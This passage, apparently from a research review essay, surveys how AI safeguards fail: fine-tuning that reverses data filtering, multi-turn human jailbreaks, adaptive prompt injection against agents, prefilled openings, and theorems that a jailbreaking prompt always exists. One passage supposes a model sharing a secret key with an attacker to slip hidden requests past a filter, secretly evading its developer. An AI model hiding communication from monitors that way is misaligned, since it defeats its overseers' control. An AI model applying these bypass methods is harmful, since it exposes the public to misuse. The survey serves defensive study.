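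To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, whereas it quickly undid circuit breakers. Filtering was also more durable than refusals, which fine-tuning on Alpaca was enough to weaken.

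Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little for someone who can find the right paper, because that person could read it without help. That argument is fair for a single fact in an abstract, but less reassuring for a capable agent that can search many papers and combine what it finds. These small models couldn't do that. They also had no chat training, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

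O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker with the equipment and skill for 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter takes less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable training text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to create, though they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

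### When the missing data are public

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in a field where suitable data are easy to get. They used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers of biological models often publish the weights and have relied mainly on filtering to make them safer. These models don't refuse anything, so the study tests only the effect of missing knowledge.

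The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full database of proteins and others on versions without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at filling in missing amino acids in viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Predictions are scored by how well their ranking of mutations matches laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, about a third as much. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from retroviruses, and predictions for some other families of viruses barely got worse.

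The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had filtered out. This restored performance at every model size, and even the largest model needed at most 20 hours on one data-centre chip, or about $80. In its summary, the institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The compute required rose steeply with model size. Restoring the ability to fill in viral sequences took about 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) for a model with 150 million parameters, 4 to 5 for one with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for the largest. If this trend continued, reversing a filter on a much larger model would take considerably more compute, but three sizes are too few to predict how much.

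Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests suggesting that harmful knowledge can persist in a model's hidden layers even when developers filter its training data, and that common techniques can recover it. Related data that the developers kept might let the model infer some of what they removed.

### A habit of refusing or an absence of knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker can undo it by fine-tuning the model on some examples of compliance, which can be harmless and on any subject. If filtering has kept the knowledge out of the model, the attacker has to supply that knowledge to restore it by fine-tuning. This is a serious obstacle for someone without expertise, who is also the person a model could help most, but it is hardly an obstacle if the data are in a public database.

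TAR's biology version was meant to remove knowledge, but the way the knowledge came back suggests that the training had only taught the model another habit. This may be a general problem with methods applied after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues mention the alternative of confining dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during pretraining. The developer can then delete those weights before release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

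Filtering can't replace refusals, because it only covers subjects that the developer can define and find in the training data. It also doesn't seem to prevent general tendencies, such as trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and generally harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text. Other researchers had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. A model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and decline it.

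Hacking is hard to place in this scheme because it depends partly on specific facts about attacks and partly on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. The clearest case of a company trying to reduce a model's hacking ability is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would have made without the removal.

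The removal may also have come too late in training to work as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the training after pretraining. If so, whatever Kimi K3 learned about attacks in pretraining is probably still in the weights, and fine-tuning might restore the lost ability cheaply. The lower score can't settle this, because it measures the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model anyway, since FAR.AI got past its refusals just by supplying the opening of its reply, and a model that scores 81% can still do a great deal of damage.

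## Where are refusals still weak, and could any training close the gaps?

Most people who want to misuse a leading commercial model can't change its weights, so they have to get past its safeguards by writing to it or by planting text that it will read. Their chances of success depend on the subject, the developer and the form of the input. Refusals have looked strongest against a single request in plain text.

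### Long conversations

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B against experienced red-teamers, who attacked them through an ordinary chat window. The team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Up to three people attempted each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes to get an answer, with as many turns as they liked. Reviewers and a GPT-4o judge then checked the apparent successes.

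| Defence | People, several turns | Any of six automated attacks, one turn | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa, which trains the model's output | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet, a closed system | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' own tests | 16.5 minutes |

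The project produced 537 successful conversations. The models tested are long out of date, and the comparison switched both from programs to people and from single messages to conversations, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the length of the conversation. But the near-zero success rate of existing automated attacks was clearly a poor guide to what people could do in 15 minutes.

The same team attacked a model protected by RMU, the unlearning method that fine-tuning can reverse. Red-teamers with no technical background in biosecurity got answers to 51.2% of 43 questions on the subject, while the six automated attacks together got answers to 25.6%. So a chat user could recover some of the supposedly removed knowledge without fine-tuning the model.

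Developers' multi-turn tests of models released in 2026 show little change from one release to the next. In tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 did about as well as their predecessors. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model behaved in line with Opus 4.8 over several turns, although some replies on harm reduction were too detailed. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception, but OpenAI hasn't quantified its gain. These results don't show that conversations are as risky as they were in 2024, because scores that haven't changed could still be high.

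Conversations are likely to be harder to defend. In a gradual attack, no message is much worse than the one before it. The model's own earlier answers also become part of the text it is continuing, much as a prefilled opening does. OpenAI also gave multi-turn attacks less weight than prompt injection when it trained GPT-Red.

### Agents

An agent reads material that its user didn't write, and an attacker who fails can often try again. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measured how much the extra tries help. Three leading models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. The first attack in each run succeeded 0–1% of the time. When the attacker could read the defender's replies and change its approach over 15 rounds, 8.3–19.0% of runs succeeded, depending on the defender.

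The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker couldn't wear them down. It could only learn from their replies or get lucky, and luck might account for much of the rise. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the scenarios differ greatly in difficulty, so adaptation must have contributed something. Giving the attacker 15 tries without showing it the replies would show how much adaptation contributed.

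The averages also hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Safety rankings of the models varied widely between scenarios, with agreement of just 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore improve its model's average while leaving it vulnerable on one kind of task.

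Against known prompt injections, the trend is clearly upwards. OpenAI reports these scores, where 1 means that the model resisted every attack:

| Where the injection appears | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Search results and function calls, with stronger attacks | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | 0.910 |

The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.946 on the harder test, so the most capable model wasn't the most robust. A perfect score on the first test mainly shows that the test has become too easy. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection. But when users themselves asked the agent to do something malicious, Mythos 5.1 refused about as often as recent Claude models. Training seems to be improving agents' resistance to prompt injection faster than their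 refusal of malicious requests from users.

### Languages, images and audio

Early evidence that refusals were weaker in some languages was alarming but partly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues rescored attacks that had been counted as successes and found that many responses only translated the request. Refusal training also tends to carry over between languages, though it is much less certain that it does so evenly in current models. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but lower quality could mean either worse refusals or less useful help with harmful requests.

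In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that someone with a model's weights could compute tiny changes to an image's pixels that made the model comply with forbidden requests. Tests of current commercial models mostly address a simpler problem. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models on forbidden requests that combined text and pictures, and found that the models were about as safe as their predecessors. This shows that refusals extend to ordinary images, but not that they would withstand images altered in this way. Closed models are partly protected because outsiders can't compute the changes directly, but an attacker has everything needed to do so with an open-weight model that accepts images.

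There is less public evidence on audio. Best-of-N attacks worked on spoken requests in 2024, though a successful recording rarely worked twice. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would give forbidden replies in ordinary use covered only conversations that were entirely text.

### Projects split into harmless requests

Some harmful projects consist of steps that each look innocent. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes conversations in which every turn could pass a filter while the sequence leads towards something harmful. Within one conversation, a model can read the earlier turns, so better training might help. If the attacker asks each question in a new conversation, the model sees only a single innocent-looking question, and refusing it would be over-refusal.

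A simplified calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, that every attacker asks a certain ten questions, and that one harmless user in ten asks any given one of them. Someone who asks a single question from the list then has about a one in 100,000 chance of being an attacker, so refusing would turn away roughly 100,000 harmless people for each attacker it stopped. If the questions were independent, someone who asked all ten would almost certainly be an attacker, with odds of 10,000 to one:

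$$10^{-6}\times 10^{10}=10^{4}$$

A chemistry student may ask many related questions, so real questions aren't independent and the evidence builds up much more slowly. But the evidence is in the combination of questions, and a model that decides whether to refuse each request separately can't use it.

OpenAI checks for patterns across conversations to detect harmful projects that have been split into harmless-looking questions. An attacker can weaken these checks by spreading the questions over several accounts or companies, and can send the most suspicious ones to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The usual attack success rate can't measure this problem because every reply would count as safe. Evaluators would have to give people a whole project and compare how far they got with and without the model.

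### Does every model have a prompt that breaks it?

Changing what developers train on might not close every gap. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it always leaves a prompt that brings it back.

Their framework scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, where −1 is very bad. It treats the model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

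$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The theorem requires three things:

- The bad part has some weight, so $\alpha>0$.
- Whatever the prompt, the bad part's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. As the bad part goes on writing, the KL divergence between its prediction of the next sentence and the good part's prediction stays above some $\beta>0$, on average, however long the text gets.

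Then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. The number of sentences that guarantees this is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The proof works like a detective weighing evidence. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model continues as its bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

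Each sentence that the bad part is much more likely to write raises these odds, on average by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$, so enough such sentences overcome any starting value of $\alpha$.

The result is worrying because the number of sentences needed grows only logarithmically as the bad part gets rarer. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family. If $\beta$ is 5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the bad part starts with a weight of one in a billion, about five sentences are enough. Training that made the bad part a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

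Other defences within the framework also delay attacks. With a protective system prompt, the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Sampling $n$ replies and returning the best one adds only a $\log n$ term to the formula. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for its good part, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single message. An attacker who proceeds gradually and never provokes a refusal might avoid much of this extra writing.

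Wolf and colleagues also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. A few sentences written by the copy made the original behave badly too, and a default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the base model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back.

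### Do the assumptions hold for real systems?

The theorem requires that a model can be split into parts, one of which stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable however long the text gets. Language models usually give every possible reply at least a tiny probability, but a tiny chance of one harmful reply does not guarantee that such a part exists. Wolf and colleagues treat this split as one workable way of modelling a language model, and leave it to others to find out how well real models fit.

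Safety training could break the third assumption. If the good part has learned that hostile users exist and that refusals follow their messages, it may assign almost as high a probability to a hostile message as the bad part does. The message would then be weak evidence for the bad part. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that training hadn't achieved this by 2023, at least for the two behaviours tested, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. It can't show whether the attack would work as easily on a model trained on many hostile conversations about weapons.

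The theorem also applies only to a model by itself, without an input filter. The prompts in its proof are samples of the bad behaviour, which a filter should easily recognise, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any innocent-looking prompt would work. Its guarantee covers only the next sentence of the reply, not a long and correct technical answer. A prompt can make a model act like a villain, but the model still can't explain how to make a pathogen if it never learned how.

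The theorem explains why making a behaviour rarer may give little protection, but it doesn't prove that anyone can break a particular commercial system. Better evidence for that comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which by late 2025 had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

### Other impossibility results

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to prove that an attacker can construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from innocent ones. In one version of the argument, the attacker and the model share a secret key, so the model can read a hidden request that looks like ordinary text to the filter. This is a rigorous form of Wei and colleagues' warning about encodings that a filter can't read. This version requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, which the paper concedes may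 seem implausible, so it is more relevant to a model that is secretly trying to evade its developer than to an ordinary chatbot. It also rules out only filters that read the prompt from outside the model. A probe inside the model might still detect the request after the model has decoded it.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails and concludes that no set of them can block every prompt that violates a policy. Even if the argument is right, the prompts that get through could be extremely rare or hard to find.

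*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, no single setting of a model's weights can meet one exact requirement on harmful inputs and a different exact requirement on harmless ones. The proof relies on the fact that a sufficiently smooth function is determined everywhere by its values on a small region. It doesn't rule out meeting both requirements approximately. For example, a polynomial can't equal 0 throughout one interval and 1 throughout another, but it can come as close to both as anyone likes. The proof also needs continuous regions of inputs, whereas real prompts are separate points, so it applies better to attacks on embeddings than to attacks with text.

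Dutt and colleagues tested for a floor by putting filters around several current models and letting the filters make more and more queries. The measured rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every kind of filter. However, they identified harm mainly by keywords. A method that wrongly flags some harmless replies would produce the same plateau even if the true rate had reached zero, so the result is weak evidence that the floor is real.

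### Harm that a refusal leaves within reach

It would help to know how much probability a refusing model still gives to harmful replies. In October 2026 Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, proposed a way to estimate it. They define the harmful reachability of a request $x$ as the total probability of all harmful continuations of up to $L$ tokens:

$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} p(y_1\mid x)\,p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_L\mid x,y_{<L})$$

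Suppose a model opens with a refusal 70% of the time and agreeably 30% of the time, and 90% of the agreeable openings lead to harmful responses. Its harmful reachability is 0.27 (0.3 × 0.9), but a tester who always takes the most likely next token will see a refusal every time.

Nobody can add up every possible continuation, so the team approximates the sum:

1. Starting from the request, keep the likeliest next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
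2. Do the same after each of those tokens, to a depth of eight. This gives at most 256 openings.
3. Have another model judge whether each opening is harmful.
4. Add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

They applied this to 100 harmful requests and four small open-weight models, first with the plain requests and then with 18 known jailbreak templates.

| Model | Harmful replies to plain requests, always taking the likeliest token | Reachability, plain requests | Requests that some template broke | Highest reachability with any template |
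|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Harmful replies were about a hundred times as reachable in Mistral as in Llama, although all four models look perfectly safe in the first column of results. Asking Mistral the same thing several times would probably get past its refusals without a jailbreak.

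The measure also predicted real behaviour fairly well. The team sampled 100 replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and a separate judge scored them. The correlation between reachability and actual attack success ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across the models. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request made attacks 2.6 to 7.4 times as successful as choosing one at random, so the measure could help a red team decide where to spend its time.

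A model with low reachability on a plain request can still be vulnerable, as both Qwen models went from 0.004 to about 0.9 once the attacker added a template. Eight tokens is only a few words, so the method mostly measures whether a reply opens badly. It would miss a model that refuses for one sentence and then complies, and would wrongly flag one that starts to comply and then recovers, as Qi and colleagues trained theirs to do. Limiting each step to two tokens can also leave out a lot of probability. Outsiders can't run the test on most closed models because it needs individual token probabilities, but developers could run it on their own models.

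### Who gains more from computing power?

If training can make harmful replies rare but not impossible, the outcome depends on how much effort it takes to find them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2024) compared what attackers and defenders gain from extra computing power, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests involved classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because these tasks make success easy to judge.

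Larger models weren't reliably harder to attack unless someone had trained them for safety. Adversarial training worked quickly, and on several tasks cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. But attack success also rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. To compare the two sides, the team held success at 2% and measured how much computing $A$ the attacker needed after the defender had spent $D$ on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

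$$A=c\,D^{m}\qquad\text{with } m<1$$

If $m$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled their spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. At every model size tested, the attacker could keep up with a proportionally smaller increase in spending. The defender did even worse against a kind of attack left out of training. Models trained against text added at the end of a prompt didn't reliably resist text added at the beginning, whatever their size.

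The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, however, because $c$ increased. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Today's leading models are far larger than any in the study, but they do more than classify text, so extrapolating the trend that far is risky. The team also used a training method that needs a lot of compute, and training against attacks on embeddings and hidden layers, which needs less, might change the slope.

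The slope also leaves out how often each side has to do the work. A defender trains the model once and protects every copy, while the attackers in this study had to compute a new attack for each example. If thousands of people each need their own attack, defence may take much less compute overall than attack, even when $m$ is below 1. A universal jailbreak reverses this, because one person finds it and everyone else can copy it.

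AI attackers make it easier for both attackers and defenders to find successful attacks. Liu and colleagues developed self-play because defenders who only patch attacks after they appear are always behind. OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the company's hardest direct prompt-injection test one-sixth as often as its best production model from four months earlier. Attackers can use the same approach. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks by pooling three attacking models as with the best one alone, so a defender who trains against only one attacking model may miss many attacks that other models would find.

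Complicated jailbreaks used to make models noticeably worse at the task, which limited the harm, but this effect is disappearing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at length. The strongest known attack on deployed filters barely reduced the models' performance. The Anthropic team advises developers not to count on lost performance when they argue that a model is safe.

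### What cost and delay can buy

The impossibility results show that a jailbreak exists, which people often confuse with the claim that an attacker could feasibly find it. None of these results measures how much effort the search would take. Passwords are useful even though every password-protected account has a short string that opens it, because that string is hard to guess. Language models are easier to attack in this respect, since a near miss reveals nothing about a good password, whereas a partial answer from a model can help an attacker improve the prompt.

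Making the search longer is worth more when somebody is watching. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failed attempt gets the attacker's account banned with probability $d$. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and nobody is monitoring, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure instead carries a 1% chance of a ban, the attacker succeeds before losing the account only about a third of the time and needs three accounts on average. If training then halves the success rate, the attacker needs five. The developer may also use the time these attempts take to find and repair the weakness. Needing five accounts won't stop a well-funded group, and it is not enough protection if a single answer could lead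 to mass deaths, but it would discourage many casual attackers.

For an open-weight model, $d$ is zero, because nobody can ban an attacker who runs the model on their own computer. The formula then gives 1 for any $p$ above zero, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, and training can only change how long it takes.
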